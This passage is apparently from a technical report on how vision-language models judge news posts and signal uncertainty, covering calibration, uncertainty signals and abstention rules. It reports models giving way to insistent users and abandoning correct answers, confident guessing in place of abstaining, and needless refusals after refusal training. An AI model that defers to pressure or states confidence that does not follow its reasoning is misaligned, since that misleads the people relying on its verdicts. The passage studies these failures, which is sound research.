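A later experiment suggests that stating a penalty for errors only partly fixes the problem. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and told them how declining to answer would be scored. The models declined more often when the rules favoured it. But under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Either the models overestimated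 their chances of being right, or a habit of answering, learned in training, outweighed the instructions.

Some critics blame customers more than leaderboards. In Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, a commentator named Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question, so business incentives work against OpenAI's remedy. heise online's *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea* recalls that ChatGPT was noticeably cautious at its launch, but users soon wanted more authoritative answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human feedback rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. If these accounts are right, better leaderboards alone would not be enough. However, like the leaderboard argument, they identify an incentive for overconfidence and infer that it is the cause.

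### An accurate model that often guesses

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions in text. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. The blog Live in the Future reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on this test, but guessed on nearly nine in ten of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Scoring by accuracy alone rewards a model like this because it doesn't penalise wrong guesses.

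The test doesn't use news images, so a model's rate could be quite different when it judges a photograph with a caption. The rate also covers only the questions the model doesn't get right, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on half of the rest makes 10 errors. A model that gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on a fifth of the rest has a lower rate but makes 12 errors.

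A developer can still build a model that guesses much less while the same leaderboards are in use. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini, for example, declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions. Even if the pressure that Kalai and colleagues describe is real, developers evidently have some choice in how they respond to it.

### Plausibility and style instead of proof

A model may also sound sure of a verdict because the post looks like others it has learned to call true or false. Ai and colleagues argue that models pick up features that often accompany fake news, such as low-resolution pictures, certain colours, emotional words like "shocking" and particular news sources. None of these proves a claim false, since a witness to the Tarnbeck flood might also post a blurred picture with an excited caption.

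The survey argues this but doesn't test it directly. The closest evidence it reports comes from DriftBench, which compares realistic news posts with versions that generative AI has varied in style and content. The table shows, in percent, each model's accuracy and the shares of real and fake posts it labelled correctly.

| Model and version of the posts | Accuracy | Real posts | Fake posts |
|---|---|---|---|
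| GPT-4o-mini, realistic | 83.3 | 75.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, varied | 64.4 | 35.7 | 93.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, realistic | 88.3 | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, varied | 72.4 | 53.5 | 91.4 |

Both models lost accuracy on the varied posts because they called many more real posts fake. GPT-4o-mini answered "fake" for about 58% of the realistic posts and 79% of the varied ones. Ai and colleagues write that Claude caught far fewer fakes in the varied set, but their table shows it caught slightly more.

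This fits the idea that models judge by appearance, but the variations changed the content as well as the style. Signs of AI generation might also give a model some reason for suspicion. The results concern accuracy, so they don't show how sure the models were.

Ai and colleagues propose a better test that changes only details that should not matter. If adding "shocking" to the Tarnbeck caption turned the verdict from true to false, style would be the cause. Changing the caption's place and date to Valencia on 30 October 2024, however, should change the verdict, because the photograph would then be in context.

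### Does the picture affect the answer?

A model can describe a photograph in detail and still give an answer that doesn't depend on the photograph. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tested this by asking a model a question about a picture, blurring the part the question was about, and asking the same question again. For the question "Is there a spoon in the image?", one program picks out the word "spoon", another finds the spoon in the picture, and a third traces its outline to mark the area to blur.

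The measure compares the model's probabilities for its next token before and after the blur. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of token *y* with the clear picture and *q*(*y*) is its probability with the blurred one, the Visual Sensitivity Index is

VSI = Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

Suppose a model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10% with the clear picture. If blurring the spoon changes these to 85% and 15%, the index is 0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.85) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.15), or about 0.01. If the blur changes them to 50% each, the index is about 0.37. Zhang counts an index below 0.05 as insensitive.

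Across the six open models and three sets of questions Zhang used, between 40% and 97% of cases were insensitive by that standard. But when Zhang blurred the whole image for Qwen3-VL-8B, only about 6% of cases stayed below the threshold, so the result doesn't mean that the models ignored pictures altogether.

To find where the information got lost, Zhang took 83 insensitive cases and trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's visual encoder. The classifier could tell blurred pictures from clear ones 72–79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models' most likely token changed in only 2–11% of the cases. Zhang concludes that the encoder's output reflects the change but the language model often doesn't use it.

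That conclusion is plausible, but detecting a blur is easier than recognising what it hides. An unchanged answer can also be reasonable, because a laid table with a bowl of soup suggests a spoon even if the spoon is blurred. Less sensitive answers weren't always wrong more often. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong in 10.5% of the fifth of cases where it was least sensitive and in none of the fifth where it was most sensitive. On another set, it was wrong in 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive.

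Zhang shows six cases in which three models gave a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99, and blurring the relevant area of the image made almost no difference. The errors included denying that objects in plain view were there and misreading colours.

A similar test would work for the Tarnbeck post. If blurring the Spanish number plates left the probability of "true" unchanged, the plates would have had little effect on the verdict, even if the model's explanation mentioned them.

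### When the text contradicts the picture

The caption may influence a model's answer as well as the picture. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) started with 920 multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs that all eleven models in the study had answered correctly. They then sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer. For a picture of a bird in flight, they might insist that the bird was sitting, point to its supposedly folded wings, claim expertise in image analysis or describe a feeling of calm.

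The table gives the percentage of questions that some of the models still answered correctly after one message.

| Model | Average | Argument | Repetition | Emotion | Claimed expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6 | 90.7 | 62.3 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 79.6 | 26.4 | 87.4 | 86.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 64.7 | 45.4 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4 | 10.5 | 59.3 | 23.3 | 16.6 |
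| GPT-4o-mini | 16.3 | 14.0 | 16.9 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| All eleven models | 51.7 | 43.5 | 50.9 | 61.5 | 51.3 |

The models had answered every question correctly before the message, and the pictures and questions stayed the same, so the false text caused most or all of the loss. Neither a lack of knowledge nor an inability to read the picture can explain it.

The messages also changed the models' confidence. Before the messages, InternVL3-8B gave the wrong answer a probability below 25% on almost all the questions where it later switched to that answer. After up to four messages, 28.7% of those wrong answers were in its highest confidence band. Where it kept the right answer, it became less confident, and the share of those answers with a probability above 99% fell from 84.9% to 38.8%.

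Zhang and colleagues don't settle why this happens. Repetition alone adds no evidence, yet it reduced GPT-4o's score to 26.4%. This looks more like deference to an insistent user than a new judgement about the bird. A neutral request to check again would help distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the same models might resist pressure better in normal use.

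A false caption differs somewhat from a user who argues, because the caption is part of what the model has to check. But the errors can look alike, as when Grok repeated the caption that placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv. In Lai and Huang's experiment, GPT-5.1 did far better after describing a picture without the false text, which suggests that deference to the user isn't the only cause.

Telling models to examine the image carefully and answer from what it shows raised the four commercial models' average scores by only 4.4 to 8.6 points, and GPT-4o-mini still got just 22.9% right.

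### Expected calibration error

Judging a model's stated confidence requires many answers, since a single wrong answer at 90% confidence proves nothing. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the total number of answers. Zero is the best possible result.

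Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. In the first group 45 verdicts (75%) are right, and in the second 26 (65%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the first group and slightly underconfident in the second, but ECE ignores the direction of the error.

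A model can get a low ECE without assessing its individual answers. If it gets 90 of 100 flood posts and 60 of 100 election posts right, and gives 90% confidence on every flood post and 60% on every election post, its ECE is zero. But the ten wrong flood verdicts have the same 90% confidence as the right ones. The model would give 90% for the Tarnbeck post whether or not it had read the number plates correctly.

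### Confidence that doesn't follow the reasoning

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether real models behave like this. The models describe a picture, reason about it, give an answer and then write a confidence score from 0 to 10. If the score depends on the earlier steps, changing those steps should change the score.

In the replacement test, the researchers swap one step for a substantially different version and leave the others alone. They compare the model's probabilities for the eleven possible scores before and after the swap using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. They treat anything up to 0.1 as almost no change. The table shows how often the swap made almost no change in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, before and after training to improve its calibration.

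| What the researchers replaced | Before calibration training | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Even before calibration training, replacing the model's answer usually had almost no effect on its confidence. For example, if the verdict on Tarnbeck changed from "true" to "false", the model's stated confidence might well stay the same.

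The calibrated model appears to do worse, but the measurement may exaggerate the difference. It writes separate scores for perception and reasoning, and Yang and colleagues average the changes in the two. If a new description of the picture changes only the perception score, the average halves the effect. In the larger 8-billion-parameter models, the increase for picture descriptions was also much smaller, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

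In the masking test, Yang and colleagues hid none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the model's earlier reasoning steps while it wrote its confidence score. Confidence fell modestly as they hid up to three quarters of the steps, then rose when they hid them all. A model that relied on its reasoning should have become less sure as more of it disappeared. However, the final rise may partly reflect how a model reacts to the unusual condition of seeing none of its reasoning.

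Calibration training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average expected calibration error (ECE) across ten tests from 0.402 to 0.081. Hiding all the earlier reasoning steps lowered the model's average confidence by 7.9 points out of 100 before the training, but raised it by 1.8 points afterwards. The trained model therefore no longer seemed to base its confidence on its own reasoning.

These results are compatible because ECE compares averages over many answers, while the masking test examines what produces each score. A model could learn from training how often it succeeds on each kind of problem and state that rate, as in the example of floods and elections. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation, but their tests don't prove it.

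After calibration training, the model gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 77% of the time, up from 56%. Its confidence can therefore serve as a rough warning that an answer may be wrong, though not as evidence that the model has checked its work.

Yang and colleagues also measured a model's confidence just before it expressed doubt, with words such as "wait" or "let me recheck", and again after the sentence containing the doubt. In the smaller model without calibration training, confidence moved by no more than 2 points out of 100 in 78.5% of cases, and it did not tend to fall. It needn't always fall, since noticing a mistake can lead to a better answer. But in one example the model expressed doubt six times, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

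If news verdicts work the same way, a knowledge cutoff would make the problem worse. A model that had learned to state 80% confidence in its verdicts on flood posts might still do so after its cutoff, even if its accuracy on new floods had fallen to 60%. Most of Yang and colleagues' tests were mathematics problems with pictures, so confirming this would require testing models on dated news posts from before and after their cutoffs.

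## Which signals reveal that the model does not know?

A badly calibrated confidence score can still help identify wrong verdicts, as long as it ranks them below the right ones. If a model assigns 99% confidence to its right verdicts and 95% to its wrong ones, both figures may be far too high, but a system could still find the wrong verdicts by checking everything below 97%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a signal scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and a signal no better than chance has 0.5. Below 0.5, the signal scores wrong answers above right ones more often than the reverse.

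A signal can have a high AUROC without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on the same topic. In the earlier example, the model's confidence is just its usual success rate for each topic, 90% on 100 flood posts and 60% on 100 election posts. Its 150 right and 50 wrong answers form 7,500 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 3,600 pairs and ties in 3,300. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70. Within either topic, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5. Several of the signals below score about 0.70 on mixed sets of questions.

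### The probability of the answer

A developer can record the probabilities the model assigned to "true" and "false" when it chose between them. This takes no extra computation, but it needs an interface that returns the probabilities. OpenAI's API returned them for GPT-4o, while a chat app shows only the text.

Longer answers contain many such choices. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, calculate the entropy at each one:

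*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

The sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Seifi and colleagues tested twelve open vision-language models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on six sets of questions about pictures. The entropy of the most uncertain token predicted errors slightly better than the average entropy over all tokens.

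The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable token. If "true" has 60% and "false" 40% at a temperature of 1, they have about 98% and 2% at a temperature of 0.1, so almost every answer looks certain at low temperatures. When Seifi and colleagues reran the models at a temperature of 1, AUROC on short answers rose from 0.62 to 0.75. A one-word choice between "true" and "false" would probably gain less, because changing the temperature makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing how they rank the posts.

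On long answers the AUROC was only 0.57, because a paragraph can be wrong even when no single word in it is uncertain. The signal's reliability also varies between models. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains a particular object, Zhang found that answer probability had an AUROC of 0.85 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.54 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Asking the model how sure it is

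Verbalised confidence needs only text, so it works with any chatbot. Zhang showed each model the question and its own answer, then asked for its confidence from 0 to 100. On POPE, the AUROC of this stated confidence was typically 0.55 to 0.65. Between 4% and 11% of the replies contained no number, and rewording the request changed one model's AUROC by up to 0.06.

A model's stated confidence often doesn't follow its own reasoning, and it varies too little to rank answers. In the tests by Seifi and colleagues, 80.7% of the readable scores were the highest the scale allowed. Answers with the same score can't be ranked against each other, however much they differ in quality. The average AUROC was 0.60, and larger models did not fix the problem.

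A variant called P(true) avoids the ties. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks it to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reads the probability of "True" instead of the generated text. This requires a second run and access to the probabilities. P(true)'s AUROC averaged 0.71 and rose with model size, from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest.

P(true) performed much worse in another study. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Seifi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.72, while Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) report 0.55 in *Grounded or Guessing?*. The two groups used different questions and scored them differently, so both figures may be correct. But a developer can't assume that a model's published AUROC will hold for other questions or scoring methods.

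The kind of question matters in text-only tests too. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that having a model check its own answer clearly helped several models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but was much less reliable on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. False news stories may be more like TruthfulQA, because a model that has absorbed a misconception is likely to repeat it when it checks its answer.

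### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that has no firm answer may give different ones when asked again. To use this, a developer asks the same question perhaps ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. Another model then puts answers with the same meaning into one group, by checking whether each answer implies the other. If group *k* contains a share *p*ₖ of the answers, the entropy of the grouped answers, called semantic entropy, is

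*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose a model says ten times where the Tarnbeck photograph was taken. Six answers name Valencia, three name Venice and one names Tarnbeck. The entropy is

*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

If all ten answers name Tarnbeck, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Repeating the question shows only whether the model's answers vary. A false belief from training, or a habit of copying the caption, can produce the same wrong answer every time. Grok, for instance, twice said that the same photograph from Gaza was taken in Yemen.

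Agreement between different procedures can fail in the same way, as it did for Luo and colleagues' two GPT-4o checkers.

Entropy across repeated answers works poorly as a signal for true-or-false verdicts. With only two possible groups of answers, it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and all ten answers may easily be the same. Seifi and colleagues found that ten answers fell into 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average for multiple-choice questions, but more than five for open questions. Asking "Where and when was this picture taken?" should therefore reveal more uncertainty than asking "Is this post true?"

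The table gives the AUROC of several signals in their study by answer length. A run is one pass of the model over the question. Kernel language entropy uses the same ten answers as semantic entropy, but measures how closely they are related instead of sorting them into fixed groups.

| Signal | Runs | Short | One sentence | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
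| Most uncertain token, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Combination | 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The combination uses the most uncertain token for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. It also runs the model again, allowing it to reply "UNKNOWN", and treats the original answer as doubtful if it does. This reply was a poor signal by itself, with an average AUROC of 0.60, but it caught errors that the scores missed. Seifi and colleagues tuned the combination on examples from the same sets of questions, so it may do worse on unfamiliar material.

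### Changing or removing the picture

A developer can also check whether blurring or removing the picture changes the answer. Comparing the answers requires only the model's text output, while comparing their probabilities also shows smaller changes.

On POPE, Zhang found that measuring the change after blurring the picture helped where answer probability was weak. For Qwen3-VL-8B, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.544. The change after blurring the relevant part of the picture scored 0.591, the change after blurring the whole picture scored 0.619, and the two blurring signals together scored 0.636. These figures leave out 141 of the 500 questions, mostly because the model's output was unusable. For LLaVA-NeXT, the two blurring signals together scored 0.64, far below answer probability at 0.85.

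Across six models and three sets of questions, answer probability was the best signal in 10 of 18 cases. A combination of signals that included blurring was best in seven, and blurring alone in one. Zhang chose the winner in each case after seeing the results, which favours the combinations because there were more of them. Still, sensitivity to blurring was almost unrelated to stated confidence on POPE (correlations from −0.08 to 0.05), so the two can catch different errors.

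Blurring did best on some questions about diagrams and charts. Its AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL-32B was 0.87 in science and 0.85 in mathematics, though from only 46 and 34 questions. For the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, the mathematics figure was 0.29, so the answers most sensitive to the picture were wrong more often. A fixed rule of trusting sensitive answers would have tended to favour that model's wrong answers.

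Altering the picture between repeated answers did not help on average. In tests by Seifi and colleagues, VL-Uncertainty, which changes both the picture and the question before each new answer, had an AUROC of 0.71, the same as semantic entropy.

For a news post, this signal can reveal that a verdict rests on the caption alone, which isn't always a fault, since a caption may contain an impossible date. A verdict that depends on the image can also be unreliable. A model may answer "true" because the Tarnbeck photograph plainly shows a flood, and change its answer when the photograph is removed, even though it cannot tell where the flood was.

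### Reading the model's internal states

While a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that don't appear in the answer. A researcher can record the hidden states for thousands of questions, mark which answers were right, and train a small classifier to predict errors from them. This requires access to the model's internals, which the companies behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT don't give to outsiders.

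Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained their classifier, BICR, on 20,000 everyday questions about pictures. It reads the hidden state at the last token before the model begins to answer, so it can flag a question before there is an answer to judge. In training, BICR also sees the hidden state for the same question with a black rectangle in place of the picture. For each question that the model answered correctly with the real picture, training adds a penalty:

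penalty = max(0, γ − (*p*_real − *p*_black))

Here *p*_real and *p*_black are the classifier's confidence with the real and the black picture, and γ is the gap the researchers want between them. If γ is 0.2 and the two scores are 0.8 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.1. The classifier learns to be less confident when the hidden state suggests that the picture contributed nothing. After training, the classifier needs only the real picture.

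Averaged over five open models, BICR had an AUROC of 0.786. A classifier with the same design but trained without black images reached 0.766. Asking the models to state their confidence gave 0.656, and P(true) gave 0.557. Most of BICR's advantage over asking therefore comes from reading the models' internal states, and training on black images adds about 0.02.

The test questions included medical images and financial charts, which were absent from the training set, so the classifier did not only memorise one kind of question. But Khanmohammadi and colleagues calculated the AUROC over all the test sets together so, as with the flood and election posts, a classifier scores higher if it recognises that medical questions are harder than questions about household objects. BICR's lead over the other classifiers in ranking answers was less consistent on the harder sets.

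Text-only experiments suggest that a model's hidden states contain information that its outputs only partly express. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Stated confidence was worse than answer probability at separating right from wrong answers, but it helped predict when a model would decline to answer, after controlling for answer probability. The hidden states carried more information than either measure.

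Kumaran and colleagues also changed the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. They took the average difference between its states for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference to the hidden states as the model ran made it decline questions less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often. The internal signal therefore affects whether the model answers, but it isn't necessarily correct, since a model with a strong false belief would presumably have a high-confidence state too.

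### Learning where the model's knowledge ends

Researchers who know the right answers can avoid the problem of stable false beliefs. They ask a model each question many times and count how often it is right, so ten identical wrong answers count as ignorance rather than certainty. They then train a model to recognise the questions it would fail. Nobody can score answers this way for a story that broke an hour ago, so the model has to apply what it learned from older questions.

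Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, collected ten answers per question from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old and small model, and counted a fact as known if at least seven were right. The questions concern clear pictures of often obscure things, such as rare species, so errors should come mostly from missing facts rather than misread images. In the test set, 40% of the questions were unknown to the model, but its answers admitted ignorance on only 1.8% of all questions, or about one in 22 of the unknown ones.

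Training on example refusals raised the model's admissions of ignorance from 1.8% to 32.7% of all questions, which covered about four fifths of the unknown ones. But the share it answered correctly fell from 45.8% to 34.4%. A different training method, which rewarded the model for preferring a right answer to a needless refusal, kept correct answers at 45.9% but raised admissions of ignorance to only 14.1%. Evidently the model had not learned to reliably tell what it knew from what it didn't.

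The closest test to recent news comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference*. They took 30 answers per question from Qwen-VL-7B, had a larger model score each from 1 to 5, and trained two detectors on the average scores. One detector gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to search, and the other a graded score. They tested both on Dyn-VQA, which includes questions whose answers change quickly, questions that need several steps, and questions that need knowledge about what a picture shows. The table gives the share of questions that each method sent to a search engine.

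| Questions | Asking the model | Yes-or-no detector | Graded detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyn-VQA, Chinese | 6% | 96% | 84% |
| Dyn-VQA, English | 14% | 90% | 76% |
| Visual7W, ordinary questions about pictures | 31% | 35% | 3% |
| NoCaps, describing a picture | 0% | 38% | 0% |

Simply asking the model led to a search more often for ordinary questions about what was in a picture than for questions about changing facts. The graded detector triggered searches more often for the questions about changing facts. On the English Dyn-VQA questions, it raised the model's score from 21.6 to 32.1 out of 100, close to the 34.9 from searching every time. Asking the model raised the score to 23.5.

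The detector may have learned more about which kinds of question need a search than about this particular model's knowledge. Chen and colleagues used the detector trained on Qwen-VL-7B's answers to decide when GPT-4o should search, and GPT-4o's score on the same questions rose from 45.4 to 48.8. The two models' knowledge surely differs, so a detector that works for both is probably responding largely to the question. That could be enough for breaking news, because no model's training data includes this morning's events. It would help less with a claim like Barron Trump's Senate run, which looks new but depends partly on old facts.

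### Asking whether the model has any basis for the claim

One can ask what a model bases its verdict on instead of how sure it is. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a two-stage, text-only probe to find claims that GPT-4o-mini could not check from memory.

In the first stage, Guo and colleagues asked the model about 20 events or running news topics. For each, it had to state the year, whether it had reliable knowledge, whether the event came after its training cutoff, any specific facts it could recall, and its confidence from 1 to 5. For eight, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the March 2024 bridge collapse in Baltimore, it reported no reliable knowledge, recalled no facts and gave a confidence of 1. The researchers judged these eight to be beyond its knowledge. For the other 12, it reported reliable knowledge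 and a confidence of 4.

In the second stage, GPT-4o-mini judged 800 false claims that GPT-4o had written about those eight events, and named the basis of each verdict. It chose "no basis" for 398 claims, general knowledge for 370, only a resemblance to a familiar conspiracy theory for 31, and recall of specific facts for one. General knowledge can be enough to judge a claim even about a new event. For example, a model can doubt that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people without any news from 2024.

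These reports gave some indication of which false claims the model would have more trouble spotting. In a later test, GPT-4o-mini played various American adults and rated how believable claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. It rated true claims 1.27 points higher than the false claims for which it had reported general knowledge, but only 0.28 points higher than those for which it had reported no basis.

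Both stages rely on the model's self-reports, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody checked these against its training data. The self-report looks doubtful for at least one of the eight events, Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government. According to one of the study's own true claims, the Heritage Foundation set it up in 2022, before the model's cutoff of October 2023.

"No basis" also doesn't necessarily mean that an event is too recent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose training data ran to January 2025 and so covered the events of 2024, reported no basis for 105 of 240 false claims, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 108. Guo and colleagues find this unsurprising, because GPT-4o had invented the claims and they couldn't have been in any model's training data. The probe therefore detects whether a model recalls anything about a claim, but can't distinguish invented claims from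 very new ones. The researchers also used the second stage only on false claims, so it isn't clear how often a model would report no basis for true news, which models without search are especially prone to reject.

### Which signals have faced news verdicts?

In these studies, only stated confidence and the question about a claim's basis were tested on news or fact-checking claims, and the question about basis was tested only on text. Answer probability, repeated answers, altered pictures and internal states were tested on other tasks, mainly questions about objects, diagrams, medical images and general knowledge. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) compares stated confidence, token probabilities and several measures of agreement on five sets of visual questions, none of them about news. Seifi and colleagues warn that tests in a specific field may lead to different conclusions.

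The difference could matter a lot because a model that miscounts the objects in a picture may give another count when asked again, whereas it may read the picture in the Tarnbeck post correctly and judge the story plausible every time. A direct test would calculate each signal's AUROC separately for posts dated before and after a model's cutoff, using a source such as the quarterly sets of VeriTaS.

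For news posts with pictures, evidence is mixed on whether a model's stated confidence is a reliable signal. Stated confidence was misleading in the XFacta tests when GPT-4o searched with its own questions. On the newest VeriTaS claims, a score close to zero from Claude Opus 4.6 was a useful sign that its verdict might be wrong, but Gemini 3 Flash's scores were much less useful for spotting its errors.

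*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested the confidence GPT-5.4 stated in its verdicts on 95 text-only claims. The claims covered subjects such as science, history, medicine and common misconceptions, not breaking news. Without tools, the model got 92 right, with an expected calibration error of 0.02. With web search, it got 93 right, and the error fell to 0.01. But a model that always stated 97% confidence would have been about as well calibrated, and two or three wrong verdicts are too few to show whether GPT-5.4 was less confident when it was wrong.

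Yang also built a system on the same model that could answer "uncertain". It did so for six of the 95 claims and got 87 of the other 89 right. GPT-5.4 with ordinary web search answered all 95 and also gave two wrong verdicts.

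## How should a system choose between answering, searching and abstaining?

The best action depends on how likely a verdict is to be right and on what each outcome costs. Suppose a right verdict costs nothing, an abstention costs 1 and a wrong verdict costs 4, the same proportions as in VeriTaS's squared errors. If a verdict is right with probability *p*, answering has an average cost of

4 × (1 − *p*)

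If a wrong verdict has a loss of 4 and an abstention a loss of 1, the system should answer only when *p*, the probability that its verdict is right, is above 75%, and otherwise abstain. In general, if the losses are *W* for a wrong verdict and *A* for an abstention, the system should answer only when *p* is greater than 1 − *A* / *W*. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces rules of this kind to work by Chow in 1970. Kalai and colleagues' 3-point penalty gives the same losses, since a wrong answer scores 4 points less than a right one and an abstention scores 1 point less.

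The harm from a wrong answer depends on who is asking. Someone who lives below Tarnbeck's dam loses far more by disbelieving a true warning than by believing a false one, so a system should require more certainty to answer "false" to that person than to answer "true".

### When a search is worth its price

Suppose the model is 60% sure of its verdict on the Tarnbeck post. A search would raise the chance of a correct verdict to 90% but would cost 0.2 in time and money.

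| Action | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Answer now | 4 × 0.40 = 1.60 |
| Abstain now | 1.00 |
| Search, then answer | 0.20 + 4 × 0.10 = 0.60 |
| Search, then answer or abstain | 0.51 |

The last row treats the 90% as an average over successful and unsuccessful searches. Suppose three searches in four find a decisive page and leave the model 98% sure, while the fourth leaves it only 66% sure. If the model answers in the first case and abstains in the second, the total is 0.20 + 0.75 × 4 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.51. A system should therefore choose again after seeing the search results.

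With a search penalty of 0.2, searching isn't worthwhile if the model is already more than 95% sure, because the expected penalty for answering immediately is then below 0.2. Searching also isn't worthwhile if it would raise the chance of a correct answer only to 70%, since searching and then answering would carry an expected penalty of 1.4, compared with 1 for abstaining.

The 90% has to be the real success rate after such searches, not the confidence the model states. When GPT-4o searched with its own questions in the XFacta tests, it became more confident on out-of-context images but less accurate. On VeriTaS, where the penalties have the same proportions, search lowered Claude Opus 4.6's average error on the newest claims by 0.27, so searching would have been worthwhile with a penalty of up to 0.27 per claim. GPT-4o's error rose slightly, so searching would not have been worthwhile for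 that model even without a penalty.

### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of posts that a system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. To draw a risk–coverage curve, a researcher ranks the verdicts by confidence, counts only those above a high threshold as answers, and then lowers the threshold step by step. The table shows three points on the curve for an invented test of 100 posts.

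| Posts answered | Errors | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 surest | 2 | 4% | 2 × 4 + 50 = 58 |
| The 80 surest | 8 | 10% | 8 × 4 + 20 = 52 |
| All 100 | 18 | 18% | 18 × 4 = 72 |

Answering only 50 posts gives the lowest risk, but answering 80 gives the lowest total penalty. Verdicts on the additional 30 posts are right 80% of the time, which is above the 75% threshold, while verdicts on the last 20 are right only half the time. If confidence scores were unrelated to whether verdicts were right, the risk would stay near 18% however many posts the system answered.

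Yang's fact-checking system abstained on six of its 95 claims but still gave two wrong verdicts, as many as the same model gave with ordinary web search. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong verdict and 1 for an abstention, the system totals 14 and ordinary search totals 8, so the abstentions brought no benefit. Yang points out that five of the six unanswered claims rested on web pages, news or forums, but so did most of the claims the system answered.

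Lowering risk can also greatly reduce coverage. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B judge 1,440 claims about whether an object was in a picture. Half the claims were false. To bring the risk down to 5%, the model had to abstain on 82% of the claims.

### Telling the model what is at stake

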